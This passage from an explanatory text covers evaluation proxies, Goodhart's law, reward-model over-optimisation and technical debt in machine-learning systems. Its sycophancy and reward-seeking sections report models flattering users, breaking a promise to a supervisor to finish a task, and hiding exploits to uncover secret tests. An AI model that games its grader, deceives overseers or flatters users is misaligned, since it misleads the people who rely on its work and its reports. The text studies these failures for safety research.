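Seventeen points is a large difference, but with about as many tasks as in October, two tasks that one model did perfectly and the other failed completely could produce it. Other tests of professional work also rank the two differently. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also places Astra first on its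 set of 206 tasks, but calls it bad at software engineering.

These results needn't conflict, since the tests sample different work. An index is an average, so a model can lead on it and still trail in one area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch's test is better evidence about which model Epoch should use than about which model is better in general. Neither the index nor Epoch's tasks can replace a test on the ticket company's own tickets.

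### Tests closer to the work

Some newer benchmarks try to measure what the user would accept. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a change to a program on whether the maintainer would merge it into the project. Maintainers care whether other people can read and extend the code, which ordinary tests don't measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the best in its comparison. A maintainer's decision to merge is still a proxy, because a maintainer can accept code that causes trouble a year later, and two maintainers may disagree about the same change.

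Other benchmarks have experts compare a model's work with a person's. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one of these, OpenAI's GDPval, which draws tasks from 44 occupations. Experts judge whether the model's work is better than, worse than or as good as a human professional's, without knowing which is which. This avoids marking a correct answer wrong because it differs from the expected one.

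Grading also takes a lot of experts' time. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that it took about an hour per question. At that rate, experts would need about 66 hours to grade six models on 11 tasks, and they would have to grade again for each new release. The article also notes that GDPval measures tasks, not whole jobs. A model that writes an excellent reply to a clear request might still do badly when a customer doesn't know what to ask for.

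### Why teams use proxies anyway

The ticket company has good reason to use escalation demands, because they give results much sooner than renewals. Suppose it wants to know whether a new model changes the renewal rate from 90% to 91%. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about $16\,p(1-p)/d^2$ customers in each group, where $p$ is the starting rate and $d$ is the change it should detect. The company would need 14,400 customers per group and would have to wait up to a year for their decisions, so it could test perhaps one idea a year. If 10% of tickets lead to an escalation demand, detecting a fall to 9% takes about as many tickets per group, but at 10,000 tickets a week the trial is over in three weeks.

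The real goal may also be disputed. The support manager might count any customer who can't work as in serious trouble, while the finance director thinks of large accounts that might leave. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues observe that health has no single, precise measure, whereas insurers already record costs carefully. If a team refused to use any imperfect measure, it would probably fall back on the opinions of whoever was most senior, while a fixed proxy at least makes it harder to call every launch a success.

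A proxy is useful for choosing between two models if it ranks them in the right order, even if it doesn't equal the goal. Escalation demands may work well for ranking models that differ mainly in how they handle outages, but badly for models that differ in how they treat quiet customers. So the company needs to check the proxy against something closer to the goal every so often, and again when it makes a new kind of change. Optimising strongly for the proxy can further weaken its connection to the goal.

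### Guardrails, holdout groups and audits

A guardrail metric is a second measure with a limit. The team won't launch a change that pushes it past that limit, even if the change improves the main metric. Google's app-store team used daily active users as a guardrail when it rejected a feature that raised installs. The ticket company might use the longest waits among small customers and the system's response time.

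Guardrails cover only the harms that somebody thought of, and they also produce false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change will fail at least one 64% of the time. Requiring stronger evidence for each alarm would reduce that figure but make real harm easier to miss, particularly in a small group. A guardrail that shows no significant decline after a week may have too little data to detect one.

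Long-term holdout groups can detect effects that take longer to appear than an ordinary trial lasts. A company keeps a random 5% of customers on the old system for a year and compares their renewals with everyone else's. If it has 20,000 customers, the holdout contains 1,000, and at a renewal rate of about 90%, the difference has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. The company could easily miss a one-point effect, even though that effect may be worth a lot of money.

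A holdout also has drawbacks. Engineers must keep the old system running, and if the new one is better, the customers in the holdout get worse service for a year. The company may change the model several times during that year, in which case the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes. The outcome measured is still renewals, so the comparison can't show that the clinic stayed only because leaving was difficult.

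Human audit, in which experienced staff review a sample of tickets and what happened afterwards, gets closest to the goal. The main difficulty is that the important mistakes are rare. Suppose the company receives 2,000 tickets on a working day and the system again flags 300, including 28 of the 40 from troubled customers. The other 12 are among the 1,700 unflagged tickets, so a random sample of 400 unflagged tickets would contain about three of them. Reviewing that sample at ten minutes per ticket would take about 67 hours.

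The auditors can improve on this by reading more tickets from customers they have reason to worry about, such as small organisations that rarely complain, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A language model could do a first pass more cheaply, but it may share the faults of the system it is checking. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Some tickets don't contain the answer, so neither a person nor a model could find it there. The clinic's ticket might contain only the words "can't log in", and someone would have to phone to learn that it has no access to its patients' records.

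## When optimisation drives the metric and the goal apart

The ticket company might audit its old tickets, find that escalation demands track serious trouble fairly well, and decide to keep them as its proxy. But those tickets date from before anyone tried hard to improve the metric. Optimising a metric means searching through many possible models, settings or replies for the ones that score highest. Some of these can score highly without serving the goal, and the harder a team searches, the more of them it finds.

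This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Many measures work well as targets for years, so her wording is too strong, but measures fail this way often enough that researchers have tried to work out when and why.

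### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. Most of its examples come from outside machine learning, but all four also occur in production systems.

In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also means choosing a score with a large error. Suppose the company trains 200 versions of its ticket model and launches the one with the best offline score. That version is probably good, but the test probably also contained tickets that suited it, so it will tend to do worse after launch than it did on the test.

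The extremal variant occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy and the goal agreed. Chatbot developers often use a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. If longer answers are usually better in its training data, the reward model may learn to favour length. A chatbot trained for high reward may then write answers longer than any in that data, past the point where length helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and report that optimised models in their other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

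In the causal variant, a team changes the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Support tickets with a fast first reply rarely escalate, partly because easy problems get quick answers. If the company makes reply time a target, it can meet it by sending an automatic acknowledgement within a minute, but the problems will take as long to solve as before.

The adversarial variant requires other people with their own goals. Customers who discover that "Critical" tickets reach a senior engineer will mark a misaligned logo as critical. Support staff who get a bonus for low escalation numbers may close a difficult ticket and ask the customer to open a new one. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

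Different variants need different repairs. A larger test set would reduce the role of luck in choosing among 200 models, but more data would not make an automatic acknowledgement solve a customer's problem.

### The regressional case in numbers

Let $G$ be the goal and $\xi$ an error, independent of each other and normally distributed, and let the proxy be $M=G+\xi$. If both have a mean of zero, the expected goal at a proxy score of $m$ is

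$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

If the goal and the error also both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. A candidate with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected goal value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5, because the two have the same distribution and so contribute equally to the score on average.

Selecting for a high score on this proxy still improves the goal on average, but by less than the score suggests. A score of 4 means an expected goal value of 2. If a team tests 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the best proxy score, that score will average about 4.6, with an expected goal value of 2.3. Choosing by the goal itself would give an average of 3.2.

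Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid this effect, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. Both are partly right, because halving every score fixes the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the team still picks the same candidate. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. A model that scores 2.5 on four times as many test tickets has an error variance of 0.25 and an expected goal of 2.0, so it is a better choice than the model that scored 3, whose expected goal is 1.5.

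### Heavy-tailed errors

When a metric's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires a good candidate as well. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often. If the errors have a heavy tail and the candidates' true quality doesn't, the highest scores may come almost entirely from errors.

Suppose a company uses a reward model to score 10,000 draft replies whose true quality has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact, except that a fault adds 10 points to one reply in 1,000, regardless of quality. The score's correlation with quality is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the proxy in the previous example.

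| Replies the company keeps | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 |
| Top 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Top 100 | 2.4 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

On average, the top ten are just the ten faulty replies, so the company does no better than if it had picked at random. It would do worse than random if the same number of replies triggered the fault but all of them had a quality below −1. The overall correlation would still be 0.95, but the top ten would have an average quality of −1.5.

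*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses smooth versions of this. When the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it back to where it began. If the error's tail is thickest for the worst outcomes, the goal can fall without limit. The paper suggests that, with heavy-tailed errors, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% could be counterproductive. This threshold is better treated as a warning than as a rule, because in the example above it is 32%, although the top 1% of replies are very good.

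El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose suggestions change what its user likes. The proxy underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Among 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the best scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest proxy score got only 986 on the goal. The scoring formula gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect suggestion, so one near-exact match can decide the total, and the heavy tail is partly a result of the formula. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

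Checking whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the best candidates can mislead a team looking for trouble. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation among top scorers falls to zero while the expected goal keeps rising. This may be one more reason why Booking.com found so little correlation among models that were already good.

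### Over-optimising a reward model

Before 2022, researchers had often seen reward models fail under optimisation but hadn't measured these failures carefully, because human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

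They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-$n$ they took it to be $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, these curves fitted the gold reward:

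$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the answers improve at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that. In both cases the gold reward rises and then falls, even though the proxy score continues to rise. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ selection would give:

| Answers per prompt ($n$) | KL divergence | Gold reward |
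|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,300 | 6.7 | 0.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at about the same distance.

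The regressional formula can't produce a fall, so something else must have caused the decline after the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which answers move too far from the reward model's training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The gold model also stood in for human judgment, and its errors may resemble those of the proxies. The experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they really want.

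*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in some newer training methods that learn directly from preferences, even though they have no separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

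Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ now standing for the number of comparisons and $K$ for the permitted KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

By this formula, a team with 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, 500 times as much data, could gain only about 40% more. In the experiments, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. The gold standard was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

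### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

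According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk with each model at length before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. It weighed the good test results against the testers' impressions and launched the update.

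By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave two somewhat different accounts of the cause. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, which it called an early assessment, it said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

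Some outside accounts go further than OpenAI's own posts. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI blamed the weight it had given to thumbs-up signals, but the first post mentions those signals only as an example of how OpenAI trains its models in general. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in human evaluators, which may be true in general, but neither OpenAI post makes that claim about this update. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

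OpenAI's A/B tests probably missed the problem because they had the same error as the new reward signal. The tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so if people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, the tests would have counted the mistake as an improvement. OpenAI says only that the tests lacked the right signals.

OpenAI then changed its release rules to block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for some users, more weight on hands-on testing and fuller release notes. The expert testing, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", was the only test that had found a problem, though Willison (2025) took the name as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on vibes. Deciding when to block a launch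 still depends on judgment, because testers will find something slightly off about most models, and OpenAI can't block them all.

### Reward-seeking

Training can make a model flatter people without the model representing how it is scored. Some newer models, however, reason explicitly about the grader, the process that scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models put what the grader rewards ahead of what users or developers want. The study calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

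The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewarded some behaviour $f$ and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. For the other copy they swapped the two preferences. The measure was

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate of }f\text{ when the grader wants it}-\text{rate of }f\text{ when the other party wants it}.$$

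A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's wishes over the other party's. The documents had to describe both parties because, in early trials that described only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken without safety training. On harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, though the evidence was mixed on some tasks. They then gave an early and a late snapshot a coding task that required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then to break the promise if it wanted to finish. The table shows how often each snapshot broke it:

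| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't create the dishonesty. The snapshot became far more honest after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

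To check the method, the researchers trained models to favour a known party, and the method identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was a model trained to favour users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks. The researchers also tested an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap on one style preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

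This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but weak evidence about what customers will encounter. OpenAI never released these snapshots, and safety training might have changed the result. All four came from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. Training on invented documents could also have altered the models in ways that the researchers didn't intend. The researchers also mention a finding closer to a real product, though it too comes from testing rather than customer use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator METR found that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

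In 2022, Gao and colleagues left the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law out of their analysis because they thought their models were too weak for it. That assumption is less safe for models that reason about graders. If the ticket company used such a model, the model might behave well on tickets it expected someone to check and worse on the others, and ordinary offline tests would miss the difference.

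### What the remedies can't catch

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. The proxy score continues to rise after the goal has peaked, so the team needs to compare it with a better measure to know when to stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgments kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. The timing needn't be exact. In the invented best-of-$n$ example, any $n$ from 18 to 2,300 keeps at least about 91% of the best gain. But early stopping can't recover what has already been lost to regressional error, and it fails if the better measure has the same fault as the proxy. For example, if GPT-4o's team had planned to stop training when users no longer preferred the new version, it might well have kept going.

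Using several metrics can reduce regressional error. If a team averages four proxies with independent errors, each as noisy as the one in the earlier calculation, the expected goal at an average score of 3 is 2.4 instead of 1.5. If all four have the same error, it is still 1.5. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, for example, could easily share a bias towards flattery. Combining metrics in one reward can also cause a new problem if one is easier to raise than the others. In an experiment on school maths problems, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that unrestrained training focused too much on the reward for correct formatting, and the answers became less accurate. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combining metrics could be key to solving the problem, but leave open how to do it.

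A related approach lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no principled measure of its uncertainty. Teams can train several reward models and see where they disagree, but this won't catch an error that all of them make confidently.

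Fresh human judgments help more with the extremal variant, because people can judge the unusual answers that the optimised model now produces. Suppose a team retrains its reward model on new judgments in $k$ equally spaced rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula then becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If so, ten rounds could achieve ten times the best gain of one, but Gao and colleagues expect this to stop holding beyond some number of rounds. The extra term also doesn't reduce regressional error, and new judgments can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

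Developers also limit how far training can move a model, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked no better than stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported better results with the penalty. Its largest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 26.3% before reinforcement learning and 52.8% after training with the penalty, while training without any restraint brought only modest gains in most cases. Penalising steep gradients during training usually worked better than the KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data would justify an increase of only about 0.7.

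KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Suppose a certain reply exploits a fault in the reward model, and the original chatbot gives it once in a million answers. Training could raise that to one answer in 20, leaving the relative frequency of all other answers unchanged, for a KL divergence of only 0.49. Choosing the best of four answers from the original chatbot gives a divergence of 0.64. A limit of 0.64 would therefore allow the trained chatbot, even though about five in every 100 of its answers, on average, would be the bad one. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when rewards have heavy tails, some policy always has a very high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

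## How technical debt builds up in machine-learning systems

Mismatched data or a misleading metric can make a system fail even if its code is flawless. The severity script in the ticket example failed for a different reason. It worked for two years, then broke when the web team reworded one option on a form.

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) compared such burdens to debt, writing that shipping the first version of some code is like borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. If they don't, every minute they spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and the interest can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) gives an example. A feature that would take four days to add to clearly structured code takes six because the code is confusing,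 so the interest is two days.

In a 2009 video, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explained that the debt came from releasing a program while the programmers only partly understood the problem, and that they repaid it by rewriting the program to fit what they had since learned. He said that he was never in favour of writing code poorly. Most engineers now use the term more loosely and would include a hastily written script.

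Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that arise at the level of the whole system. In ordinary software, an engineer can rewrite the inside of a function without affecting the rest of the program, as long as the function still meets its specification. A model has no full specification and its behaviour depends on data, so a change to any program that supplies the data can change how the model behaves. A compiler will usually flag an error if an engineer deletes a function that another program uses, but not if the meaning of a data column changes.

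### Entanglement and correction cascades

The weight a model learns for each feature depends on the other features. Suppose the ticket company adds a feature for how often a customer has demanded escalations before. Customers with many past escalations also tend to have waited a long time, so retraining moves some of the weight from waiting time to the new feature. New customers have no history, so their scores fall, although nobody intended this. If the team checked only the model's overall score, it would probably miss the change. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and also apply it to learning settings and methods of selecting data.

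One possible remedy is to train separate models and combine their predictions, but this can create entanglement of its own. Say the company averages two models' forecasts of how long a ticket will take to solve. Each model's error has a variance of 4, and the errors are independent, so the variance of the average's error is 2. The team then replaces the second model with a better one, whose error variance is 3. If the new model's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's, the variance of the average becomes

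$$\frac{4+3+2(0.8)\sqrt{4\times 3}}{4}\approx 3.1.$$

One of the models has improved, but the system has got worse. Changing the weights in the average would hardly help, since even the best weights give a variance of nearly 3.

A correction cascade begins when a team needs a slightly different model and builds it on top of an existing one. Suppose the ticket model gives a certain kind of hospital ticket a score of 0.3, although half of these tickets escalate. Retraining the model would take weeks, so an engineer trains a small second model that adds 0.2 for hospitals. Months later, the team retrains the first model on more hospital tickets, and it correctly gives 0.5. The second model still adds 0.2, so the final score is 0.7 and too many hospital tickets go to senior engineers. If a third model corrects the second, the team has to change all three together. Sculley and colleagues call the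 end state a deadlock, in which improving any one part makes the whole worse. They suggest adding features to the first model so it can learn the correction itself, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

### Undeclared consumers and unstable inputs

The ticket system writes its scores to a shared log. A sales analyst finds the log and starts offering a discount to every customer with a score above 0.7, without telling the ticket team. Later the ticket team changes its training method. The new model ranks tickets in the same order but spreads the scores more widely, and the team adjusts its own threshold to match. Twice as many customers now score above 0.7, so the sales department offers twice as many discounts.

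The analyst's program is an undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under deadline pressure take whatever signal is most convenient. They recommend access restrictions or formal service agreements. Undeclared consumers can also create the hidden feedback loops described earlier.

A change made by another team can also harm the ticket model. Suppose one of the model's features is another team's score for how angry a customer sounds, and that score has always been 10 points too high. The ticket model has learned to compensate for the error. When the other team fixes it, every customer's anger score drops by 10 points, and the ticket model's scores fall. The anger score is an unstable data dependency, and improving it harmed the ticket model. The ticket team could keep using a frozen copy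 of the old anger score until it has tested the new one, but a frozen copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions.

### The old and new product numbers

Inputs that a model hardly needs can also cause trouble. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones in the data to ease the transition. New products have only a new number, but older products may have both, and the model still relies on the old number for some of them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which removes an input the model still uses.

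To see what happens next, suppose the product is an old billing program and 40% of the tickets about it escalate. The figures are invented, and the model simply adds up the contributions:

| Situation | Starting rate | From the old number | From the new number | Predicted chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers present | 5% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Old numbers deleted | 5% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
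| Model retrained earlier on the new number only | 5% | – | 35% | 40% |

If the threshold is 30%, tickets about the billing program stop reaching senior engineers. A simple schema check won't catch the fault, because a blank old number has always been valid for new products. Searching the code before the deletion might not have helped either, if the pipeline passes whole rows of the table to the model without naming the column. Retraining may not fix the problem immediately, because stored tickets from past years still contain the old numbers and the next model could learn to rely on them again.

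The last row of the table shows that the company could have removed the old number a year earlier and lost nothing, which is why Sculley and colleagues call such a dependency underutilized. They recommend regularly retraining the model with each feature left out in turn, to find those that make little difference. If two features contain the same information, the test will show that the model can do without either one, but removing both would do real harm.

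Features that add little or nothing to a model's accuracy accumulate in several ways. Some were useful until later features made them redundant. A team in a hurry may add a whole group of features because the group helps, without checking each one. Researchers also like to keep features that raise accuracy by a tiny amount.

### Glue code, pipeline jungles and dead code

A team can start quickly by writing glue code around a ready-made machine-learning package, but over time more and more of that code depends on the package's peculiarities. When a better package comes out, switching may take so much work that the team stays with the worse one. No monitoring will detect this kind of failure, because it is an improvement that was never made. Sculley and colleagues advise putting a common interface around each package so that the rest of the code doesn't depend on its details.

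A pipeline jungle is a tangle of data-preparation steps added one at a time. Suppose an early step drops tickets without an account number, because in the first year these were nearly all spam. Then the company launches its phone app, which identifies customers by phone number instead. The old step removes every app ticket from the training data, and no error appears because the step is working as intended. To find the fault, someone has to follow tickets through the whole chain. Sculley and colleagues think teams can avoid such jungles only by designing data collection and feature extraction as a whole. They say replacing an existing jungle takes a major investment but can greatly reduce later costs.

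Engineers often try out an idea by adding a branch to the live program, with a switch to turn it on. Each branch takes little work to add, but ten on-off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. Old switches are dangerous because someone may turn one on, perhaps by accident, and run code that nobody has maintained for years.

Sculley and colleagues illustrate this with a failure outside machine learning. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute malfunction on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an automated router that split customers' orders and sent them to trading venues. Knight had stopped using the router's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already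 traded, and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.

In 2012 Knight's engineers reused Power Peg's switch for a new function meant to replace Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On that server the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The SEC order describes Power Peg as a discontinued function, whereas Sculley and colleagues refer to experimental code. The case is a good warning about dead code, but it isn't evidence of how often dead code harms machine-learning systems.

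### Configuration debt

A system's configuration is the set of choices that engineers can change without rewriting the program, such as which features to use, which dates to train on and where to set the threshold. According to Sculley and colleagues, a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, yet engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought. In their examples, it has to allow for one feature that was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, another that doesn't exist before 7 October, and a third that isn't available in production, so the live system needs substitutes.

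If only one engineer remembers these facts, a colleague may copy an old configuration, extend the dates to get more training data, and train the new model on four days of wrong values. A threshold set by hand can cause similar problems. If retraining raises all the scores a little and nobody changes the threshold, the system will flag more tickets than the senior engineers can handle.

Sculley and colleagues recommend writing each configuration as a small change from the previous one, so that the difference is easy to see. They also recommend checking basic facts automatically, such as the number of features, and reviewing configurations the same way as code. In 2025, a file with the wrong number of features caused one of the year's largest internet outages.

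### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model in its Bot Management product scores every request by how likely it is to have come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its features. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network at once, because bot makers change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare (2025) gives a detailed account of how this system failed.

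A database query produced the file by listing the names and types of all the columns in a certain table. The data were spread over many machines. A database called "default" presented them as a single table, and another called "r0" held the underlying pieces. The query specified the table's name but not the database's, which made no difference as long as the account running it could see only the columns in "default".

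At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that let accounts see the columns in "r0" as well. It was part of an effort to control database access more precisely. The query now returned columns from both databases, so the file contained many duplicate features.

The program that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60. The new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, which would suggest about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.)

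Cloudflare was moving its customers from one version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to another, and the same file caused failures in both. In the new version, the code that loaded the features didn't handle the error, so the proxy crashed and visitors got an error page. The old version kept running with little sign of a problem, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block suspected bots turned away many real people, while those that didn't use it were unaffected.

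The engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, which internal errors don't usually cause. The permissions change was reaching the database machines gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too, although it ran on another company's equipment, and some of the team thought somebody was attacking both the page and the network.

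| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors in customers' traffic (elsewhere the account says 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and people start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Two affected services switch to an older version of the proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the Bot Management file is the trigger and works on restoring an earlier one |
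| 14:24 | The team stops the system from producing new files and tests an old one |
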